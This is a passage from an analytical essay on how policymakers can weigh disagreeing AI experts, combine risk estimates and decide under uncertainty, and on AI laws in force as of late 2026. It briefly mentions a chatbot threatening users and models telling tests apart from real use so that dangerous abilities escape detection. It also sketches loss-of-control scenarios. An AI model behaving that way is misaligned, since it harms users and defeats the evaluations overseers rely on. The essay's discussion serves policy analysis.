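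In these examples, the sceptics went wrong mainly when they named a particular thing that LLMs would never do, and the optimists mainly when they set a date for a change in people's working lives or for a whole chain of advances. These few famous predictions aren't a fair sample, though, because people remember the striking failures and forget most of the vague forecasts that nobody could check. Amodei's statement that general AI "could come as early as 2026", quoted in Fortune (2025), would have been hard to refute whatever happened.

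### Who gains from which opinion

The laboratories need investors to believe that general AI is close. According to Fortune's article, such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing, and many researchers regard them as marketing. Stuart Russell told Live Science in 2025 that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake and could only "double down". Employees often own shares in these companies, so researchers may also gain if the public believes in the technology.

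But not all laboratory heads say what would help them raise money. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" general AI, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind's parent company makes enormous profits from advertising, which may make it easier for him to be modest.

Warnings of extinction are harder to dismiss as marketing when they come from someone who has just left an AI company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people at the laboratories sincerely fear AI could kill everyone by 2030. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. His resignation is good evidence that he shares the fear, but we have only his word for what the others believe.

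The critics have interests too. The main selling point of LeCun's company is that LLMs aren't enough. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue the kind of program search he recommends. Marcus has founded two AI companies and earns part of his living from books and commentary in which the failings of LLMs are a central theme.

Academics rarely gain from either kind of company, but they have their own reasons to doubt the dominant method. The AAAI report says that cost keeps universities from building the leading models, and asks whether academic researchers need much larger computing budgets. Many of them can take part in the most important work only if it depends more on new ideas than on scale. The report's chapter on reasoning expresses disappointment that only 37.4% of respondents considered guaranteed correctness a necessary part of reasoning, and suggests making more effort to publicise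 formal methods, which some of the chapter's contributors have spent their careers developing.

People who study AI risk often depend on donors who already consider it serious. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe for about a decade. The institute has still published superforecasters' low estimates of the risk.

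Commercial interests may make it harder for people to change their minds, but they don't explain well where the main opinions came from. LeCun was already criticising LLMs while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on its own LLMs. Amodei was arguing for bigger models inside OpenAI, and warning about their dangers, before he had Anthropic to promote.

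## How to weigh disagreeing experts and choose under uncertainty

A minister who needs to know whether LeCun or Amodei is right about LLMs can't repeat their research. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether someone in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He thought this was sometimes possible and discussed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

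### What an outsider can check

Experts' arguments are hard for outsiders to use because they rely on many claims that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether they are true. But an outsider can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps leaving objections unanswered. The first probably knows more, even if the outsider can't judge the replies. LeCun's formula for multiplying errors did badly on this test, because it rules out a model taking back a mistake, and anyone can watch a reasoning model do that. His argument from household robots has held up much better. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers may only show that someone debates well, which matters here because so much of this dispute takes place on podcasts and X.

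Credentials help to rule out cranks, but they don't help you choose between LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award. They also cover only part of the dispute. Among the experts Field surveyed, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, and 77% had at most heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Safety researchers knew more than the others about safety concepts and slightly less about machine learning. Neither kind of knowledge makes someone an authority on how fast hospitals will adopt AI.

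On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which studies were wrong, since companies may also have chosen more promising drugs to test. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute has something to gain, so a statement against the speaker's interest is more informative than one that serves it.

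Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can look up and see. An outsider can therefore check an expert's old predictions without understanding how the expert made them. A correct prediction is stronger evidence when there were many possible answers, because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. So Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction of American restrictions on chip exports is better evidence of skill than a correct guess about whether some model would pass an exam.

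A track record is only useful for similar questions, though, and nobody has one on human extinction. Judging by each side's best-known failed predictions, an outsider could reasonably trust the optimists more about what models will soon do on a computer, and the sceptics more about how soon office work will change.

### Why a head count misleads

When three-quarters of experts agree, the value of their agreement depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right and they are therefore usually right too.

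Bayes' rule shows why. Let H be the claim that LLMs can't lead to general AI. If we learn that expert X believes H, we should multiply our odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Suppose these probabilities are 80% and 40%. The ratio is 2, so X's opinion doubles the odds. If a second expert, Y, agrees, we should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

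If Y is as reliable as X and reached the conclusion independently, this ratio is also 2. Ten such experts would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio, so ten experts who all follow X only double the odds, as X alone would. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y copies X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y would have had some chance of noticing a mistake by X.

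An expert who listens to another's reasons, looks for flaws the other missed and still agrees has added some evidence. Marcus and Sutton both doubt that LLMs lead to general AI. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between Marcus and a loyal student would be, because Marcus and Sutton want opposite remedies.

Kauk surveyed 241 language models. In most of their runs, 221 of the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and the newer models' probabilities were closer to one another than the older models' were. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data, including published estimates. If so, their closer agreement is a reason to count them as fewer independent opinions.

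The larger group can therefore have the weaker case. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. To use this argument, an outsider has to know something about how each group forms its views. Most outsiders don't know this about AI researchers, so they shouldn't give much weight to small majorities in surveys.

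### Should experts who disagree move together?

Experts who disagree with each other face a version of the same problem. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that when you and an "epistemic peer" reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, you should give both opinions equal weight. An epistemic peer is someone you think is as good as you at judging the question. The philosopher David Christensen takes a similar view and gives the example of two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Neither has good reason to be confident until they have checked the sum.

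If you always favoured your own answer instead, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without checking any of the sums. Elga thinks this is absurd, because you have learned only that the two of you often disagree.

One objection to the equal weight view is that it would require people to give up their convictions about nearly everything controversial. Elga replies that people in complicated disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers to begin with. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool and someone who sees it as an uncontrollable agent disagree about many related questions, so each has reason to doubt the other's judgement. This answers the objection, but it also makes the equal weight view much less useful here, because the view no longer requires LeCun and Hinton to move towards each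 other's positions.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and settle on 80%, although nothing has corrected their mistakes. If only one of them had misread the evidence, the other would have a better reason to stand firm. Kelly thinks your belief should depend on all your evidence, including both the original facts and your peer's opinion. He seems right, but his view is hard to follow in practice because people who have misread the evidence usually feel they have read it correctly.

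The equal weight view is also hard to apply to itself. Kelly, who rejects it, is presumably Elga's peer on this subject, so Elga should apparently become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that such views can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. He recommends moving toward a peer's opinion on many other subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

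Kelly's argument may justify LeCun in standing by his reading of the evidence, provided he has read it well. Ministers have little evidence beyond what the experts say, so they can't use the argument in the same way and still need some way to combine the experts' opinions.

### Two ways to average

Suppose one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. The simple average is

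(0.1% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

We could also average the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To get their geometric mean, we multiply them and take the square root:

√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63.

Odds of 1 to 63 correspond to a probability of about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the simple average.

The simple average is right if we think one of the experts is correct and we have no idea which. We then face an even chance that the risk is 0.1% or 20%, which makes the overall risk about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low.

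The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose an event occurs that should multiply everyone's odds by ten. The geometric mean gives 13.7% whether we combine the opinions before or after the experts update. The simple average gives 53% if we combine them first and 36% if the experts update first. There is a good reason for the higher figure. The worried expert considered the event more likely than the sceptic did, so its occurrence is a reason to trust the worried expert more. Averaging the updated opinions with equal weights leaves this out.

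The simple average gives a lot of influence to experts with high estimates, while the geometric mean gives it to experts with estimates near zero. If the sceptic lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the simple average stays at about 10%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.6% to 0.05%. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever anyone else thinks. If the worried expert instead raises theirs from 20% to 40%, the simple average doubles, while the geometric mean rises only from 1.6% to 2.5%.

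Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. By Bates's calculation, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. (The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, which is unrelated to the 1.6% above.) Even if this is right, a government may still need to know the mean. If we thought there was a 60% chance that the risk was negligible and a 40% chance that it was 20%, the risk would probably be negligible, but we would still face an overall risk of 8%.

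Neither rule works if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose both started at 5%, and each then made a different discovery that raised their estimate to 20%. Each discovery multiplied the odds by 4.75. If the discoveries are independent, someone who knows about both should arrive at about 54%, while either average would give 20%.

For the dispute about AI risk, I think the simple average is easier to defend. In its eight-week debate, the Forecasting Research Institute traced most of the disagreement to general assumptions about how the world works, which suggests that one side's assumptions may be right and the other's wrong. But weighting the two sides equally is still a judgement, and a minister who found the sceptics three times as credible as the other side would get an estimate of about 5%.

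### An invented decision table

To see how much the choice between 1.6% and 10% matters, suppose a government has three options. The losses below are invented, and a loss of 100 is the worst result.

| | Loss if AI turns out fast and dangerous | Loss if it does not | Expected loss at 1.6% | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Prepare and monitor | 35 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
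| Halt development | 10 | 30 | 29.7 | 28 |

The expected loss is

p × (loss if dangerous) + (1 − p) × (loss if not),

where p is the probability that AI turns out fast and dangerous. At 1.6%, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss, while at 10%, preparing does. The government would therefore choose a different policy depending on how it averaged the same two opinions.

With these losses, preparing is better than doing nothing when p is above 4.4%, and halting is better than preparing only when p is above 52%. A government that accepted the table wouldn't need an exact estimate. It would have to decide whether p was above 4.4%, but it could ignore a dispute between people who said 10% and people who said 40%.

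It could also use a rule that ignores probabilities, such as choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100 for doing nothing, 35 for preparing and 30 for halting, so it would halt under this rule, even if the probability of the danger were one in a billion.

Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been. If AI is dangerous, halting is best, so doing nothing has a regret of 90 and preparing a regret of 25. If AI isn't dangerous, doing nothing is best, so preparing has a regret of 3 and halting a regret of 30. Preparing therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 25.

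Each of the three options wins under some rule or some probability, so someone who already wanted a particular policy could look for a rule that supported it. The losses matter just as much:

- If halting cost 40 instead of 30 when AI isn't dangerous, preparing would have the smallest worst loss.
- If preparing cost 1 instead of 3, it would narrowly have the lowest expected loss even at 1.6%.
- If every loss in the dangerous case were ten times larger, expected loss would favour preparing at 1.6% and, by a small margin, halting at 10%.
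- If preparing barely worked, so that the loss in the dangerous case was 90 instead of 35, doing nothing would be better than preparing at 10%.

The last change suggests that research into which preparations work could be as valuable as another survey of how worried experts are.

### Robust decisions

The table treats the decision as final, but a government can prepare now and halt later if its monitors find something alarming. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, uses this ability to change course. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where the parties can't agree on the probabilities or even on a model of how events unfold. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with those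 conditions, and test it again. The parties don't have to agree on which future is likely if they can agree on a plan that does acceptably in most of the possible futures.

A water agency east of Los Angeles tested its long-term plan this way. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined a lot, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain than expected soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could then consider what to do immediately and what to delay until measurements showed that these conditions were developing.

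In the invented table, preparing is at most 5 points worse than the best option for any p up to about 61%. Doing nothing meets this standard only up to about 12%, and halting only above about 42%. So preparing is robust to a wide range of opinions about the risk. But a proper analysis would also vary the losses, and might show that preparing fails if AI improves too quickly for anyone to act on the warnings. The planners could respond by agreeing in advance on what would make them halt.

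The method doesn't remove judgement, because someone still has to choose the futures. If analysts include 900 futures in which AI progress is slow and 100 in which it is fast, a plan that succeeds in 90% of them may fail whenever progress is fast. Counting futures this way also treats them all as equally likely, which is a probability estimate nobody has defended.

### Matching confidence to the stakes

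Climate scientists often attach two kinds of uncertainty to a finding, a probability and a level of confidence. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has said with medium confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is "very unlikely" (a probability of at most 10%) to warm the world by more than 6°C in the long run. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) ask how a government should use such statements, since the usual method of comparing expected losses needs exact probabilities and doesn't account for confidence.

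Your confidence in a probability might matter when you choose between bets. For example, if you have tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen about 500 heads, you have good reason to put the chance of heads at 50%. You might also say 50% for a coin you have never seen, but with much less confidence. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, although the expected winnings are the same.

Bradley and colleagues recommend Hill's approach, which uses a series of probability ranges, each wider than the last. A decision-maker can be more confident that a wider range contains the right answer. A narrow range is good enough for a low-stakes decision, such as whether to take a bus without a ticket, but someone deciding whether to build a nuclear power station near a town should use a wider one. The decision-maker then applies a cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the smallest expected loss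 at the worst probability in the range.

Here is how this would work with the invented losses and three equally invented ranges:

| Range for p | Do nothing | Prepare | Halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% (low confidence) | 3 | 4 | 29.8 | Do nothing |
| 0.1% to 20% (medium) | 20 | 9.4 | 30 | Prepare |
| 0% to 90% (high) | 90 | 31.8 | 30 | Halt |

Each figure is the option's largest expected loss within the range. As the government demands more confidence, its choice moves from doing nothing to preparing and then to halting. This shows the role of caution much more clearly than arguing about a single probability does. The scientists supply the ranges, but elected politicians should decide how much confidence the decision requires, because that is a question of values.

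Setting the ranges is the difficult part. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply a related proposal coherently, and that adopting it might make IPCC reports misleading. The problem would be worse for AI, because a survey shows how widely opinions vary but not which range good evidence supports.

Some philosophers think all this is unnecessary. John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises governments to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". His method always gives an answer, and anyone can see which assumptions produced it. But the answer could change completely if the government guessed slightly differently.

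### The precautionary principle

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version of the precautionary principle. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does little to resolve the AI dispute, because hardly anyone involved would reject it and the disagreement is about which measures are cost-effective.

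Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would rule out every option, because every option has risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. People overlook this, he argues, because they concentrate on one danger and forget the dangers of avoiding it. Halting AI also has risks, since a country that does so may lose medical discoveries or leave the technology to a less careful rival.

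Sunstein's objection works well against a rule that treats all risks alike, but less well against one that applies only to catastrophes. He accepts that guarding against the worst case can make sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Drawing on John Rawls, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) has suggested conditions for this: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what caution guarantees, and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. For AI, the condition about gains is the most doubtful. Amodei expects AI to cure most diseases, which would matter a great deal to people dying of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect benefits, but over decades, so they might consider a short delay less harmful than Amodei does, and they oppose restrictions for other reasons.

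### Should governments use the numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely between forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

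Track records can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But such rare events hardly affect an overall score. Showing reliably which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

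They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that someone else's hunch isn't such a reason. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if it is negligible. They don't object to forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on jobs, because a forecaster can build a track record on those.

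Defenders of forecasting reply that every policy implies some probability. In the invented table, a government that tries to minimise expected loss and does nothing is acting as if the risk were below 4.4%, even if it never states a number. A reader commented under the essay that if we know so little about the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently say that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader added that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

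I find this reply persuasive, but it proves less than it seems to. A government that minimises its maximum regret would choose to prepare without assigning the risk a probability. A government that minimises expected loss only has to say whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which is easier to defend in public than a claim that the risk is 10%. The forecasters' disagreement may not matter if all their estimates are on the same side of that threshold.

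How much their disagreement matters depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 100, it makes no difference whether the true risk is one in a million or 1%, because both are below the 4.4% threshold for preparing. But some people put the harm from extinction far higher because they count the loss of all future generations. If every loss in the dangerous column were 10,000 times larger, the threshold would fall to about one in 217,000. The choice would then depend on whether the risk was one in a million or 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't detect this kind of error. Their argument is therefore most convincing against policies that rest on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

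Another comment under the essay raises a problem with using survey results in a decision table. An expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be dangerous, but expects governments to prepare and so prevent two-thirds of the possible catastrophes. The expert will put the probability of catastrophe at about 3.3%. An official who compared this with the 4.4% threshold would decide to do nothing, even though the estimate was low only because the expert assumed the government would act. Surveys would be more useful if they asked for the risk under each policy.

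Narayanan and Kapoor's test is also stricter than it looks. Preparing costs 3 in the table if AI isn't dangerous, so it doesn't do more good than harm when the risk is negligible. It would pass the test if other benefits covered the cost, for example if better computer security also prevented enough ordinary crime. Governments should adopt such policies without estimating the probability of extinction. But when a policy, like most insurance, would be wasted money if the danger never came, they have to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify it.

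## What AI policy does about the disagreement

Governments have to judge the risks of AI with less evidence than they would like, because evidence arrives slowly and the models change quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, in 2025, described the risk of acting early as adopting measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Entrenching such measures is worse than just adopting them, because companies and officials organise their work around a rule and then have reasons to keep it.

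David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industry and daily life depend on it, so it is hard to change. He worried mainly about technology becoming entrenched, and he advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. That advice suits AI rules too, since a mistaken rule does less harm if it can be easily reversed.

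The severity of the dilemma depends partly on who is right about LLMs. Illinois's governor signed a law on the most powerful models in July 2026, but its main duties start in January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, by then models will complete tasks more than 20 times longer than they could when he signed it. If LeCun is right, the delay matters less, but the law may regulate a kind of system that researchers are about to abandon. The Safety Report describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, so a sensible law has to work tolerably well in all three cases.

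Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with the dilemma by addressing some severe risks now, because waiting for conclusive evidence could be disastrous, and deferring others until researchers know more about the capabilities involved. The researchers expect to recognize the deferred risks early enough to address them. That is reasonable if progress is gradual, but it would fail if Byrnes is right that a new learning method could appear suddenly.

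### How much proof to ask for

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, he said that rules had to rest on evidence and science. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law along these lines that is meant to produce evidence about the risks as well as respond to them.

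Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues made a similar argument that year in "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science*. They want policy to be guided by evidence and to help produce it faster, for example by requiring transparency and protecting outside researchers who test models. The three leaders of the California report were among the 20 authors, so the two documents aren't independent opinions.

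Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Developers decide what to publish, and when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a written warning can lose the company a lawsuit. Legislatures may therefore wait a long time for such documents unless they require companies to write them.

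A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. If every launch had a 7% chance of disaster, a shuttle would still survive nine launches about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52).

Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research. They point out that a 2024 article by Bommasani's group didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because scientists already had strong evidence by the 1960s that smoking caused cancer, and nobody has similar evidence about human extinction from AI.

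The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The 2024 article called for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies are adopted. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do, but they say it is a reason to hurry with *process* rules, which govern how the developer does it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Both sides could therefore support a duty to report incidents and oppose a ban based on speculation.

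But a process rule can turn into a substantive one. Suppose an outside audit takes three months and a company releases a new model every four. Requiring the company to complete an audit before each release would keep every model off the market for most of its useful life. Illinois avoids this by requiring annual audits instead.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if people in the state can use them, wherever the developer is based, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

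| | In force now | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No regular outside audits required |
| New York | Main duties not yet in force | Duties much like California's, from January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nothing yet | Ownership disclosures and a ban on false safety claims in 2027; frameworks, incident reports and annual outside audits in 2028 |
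| European Union | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models; extra safety duties for the most powerful; bans on some uses | Rules for high-risk uses, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing compulsory | Companies are to agree on standards among themselves |

The sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says a developer there needs one once it is large enough to qualify, while Mondaq calls Illinois's audit requirement the first. The Illinois dates come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

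The penalties differ much more than the duties. In Illinois, a first violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The smallest company with the full set of duties has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would be less than a day's revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which is about eleven days' revenue.

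Since 2 August, the European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, partly because the technical standards were late (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*).

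The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump in September. It calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and test method.

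Congress may turn some of this into law after the Democrats take control in January, but this will probably be difficult, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), because Trump resists anything that might slow the industry. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, originally would have barred states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor has since proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

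### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

These measures are useful whichever side is right about LLMs. If scaling continues to work, they give governments earlier warning of dangerous abilities. If it stalls, the same reports would show that, and officials could relax or look elsewhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. In early 2025 they listed 15 such measures and found that the EU had enacted nine in full and the United States one.

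Audits have a weakness that doesn't depend on the technology. Illinois's auditors will check mainly whether a company follows the law and the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Stricter standards would help, but the industry group TechNet already objects that private auditors will have to make highly subjective judgements. The objection is reasonable, since there is no agreed test for whether a model might escape control.

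METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows the value and the limits of outside scrutiny, because METR saw internal evidence that its readers did not. A regulator with a right to read the unredacted assessment could check METR's judgement without revealing to Anthropic's rivals how to speed up their own work.

### Promises that depend on a discovery

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a model gains a stated ability or a stated event occurs. For example, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until safeguards reliably block such help. People who disagree about when, or whether, this will happen can still agree on the promise. A sceptic expects it to restrict the company very little, because they think the condition will never be met, while someone more worried expects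 it to matter soon.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of the frameworks are built around promises like this. Some of the promises have had effects. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year when their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

It is hard to know whether the condition has been met. The Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release. Developers can respond by acting when they can't rule an ability out, as they did with biological weapons, but then they bear the same burden for a poorly tested model as for a dangerous one.

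The promise also has to hold when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while equally capable rivals continue, the world may gain little safety and the company loses its influence. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them pauses.

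A law could solve this by binding all of them at once, but present laws mostly don't. Illinois will require developers to follow their own frameworks, but will let them change a framework if they publish the change within 30 days and give a reason. If that rule had applied in February, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge.

Weak promises about LLMs matter little to somebody who thinks LLMs are a dead end. The larger problem is that these frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them, so no promise would apply to a replacement from a laboratory that had never published a framework.

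### Making society harder to damage

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which includes absorbing and recovering from harm as well as preventing it. In their example of phishing, a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email will go to a customer or a victim, so they would rely more on email filters and browser warnings than on the model's refusal. The same reasoning supports systems for detecting new diseases and better protection for hospitals' computers.

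This is attractive because most of these defences are useful even if AI never becomes very dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar test in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*. It selected 20 policies that did well in each of five scenarios, including an arms race, international cooperation and domination by a few large companies.

However, if organisations take decades to adopt new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue, hospitals and water companies will also be slow to adopt new defences, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. Governments could shorten the delay by paying for the defences, but installing them would still take time. Resilience also works best against harms that leave people able to recover. If Kokotajlo is right that AI could soon outdo people at research and strategy, defences such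 as email filters won't be enough, and even a well-defended society might not be able to recover.

### Slowing down, or paying for a different route

A slowdown is most valuable if the scaling view is right and safety research is behind, because it would give researchers time to test systems whose successors might be harder to control. If progress is about to stall, a slowdown adds little safety and delays useful products.

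The critics' view also makes a halt harder to design. A ban on giant training runs would stop OpenAI and Anthropic but might not affect a small group working on the kind of brain-like system Byrnes fears, and researchers left idle at the big laboratories might join that group. A ban on superintelligence itself would cover every method, but officials would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lawmakers are discussing bans of this kind as well as mandatory kill switches, and one newly elected representative has called for a pause.

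Someone who agrees with LeCun or Marcus would probably favour public funding for other approaches. Most universities can't afford to compete on scale, so grants for world models or neurosymbolic systems would let them work on something they could lead. Defenders of LLMs could accept these grants as cheap insurance in case they are wrong. In 2024 Britain's research agency ARIA announced £59 million for a related programme that would use mathematical models of the world to check an AI's proposed actions.

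But the money may not improve safety. If Byrnes is right, a successful alternative would be more dangerous than the LLMs it replaced, so funders should pay from the start for work on controlling it. Investors have also given LeCun's company over a billion dollars without public help. Governments might learn more by funding what investors neglect, such as publishing failed attempts and running the same hard tests on rival kinds of system.

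### What a computation threshold assumes

Laws need some way to decide which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the American states use 10²⁶. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

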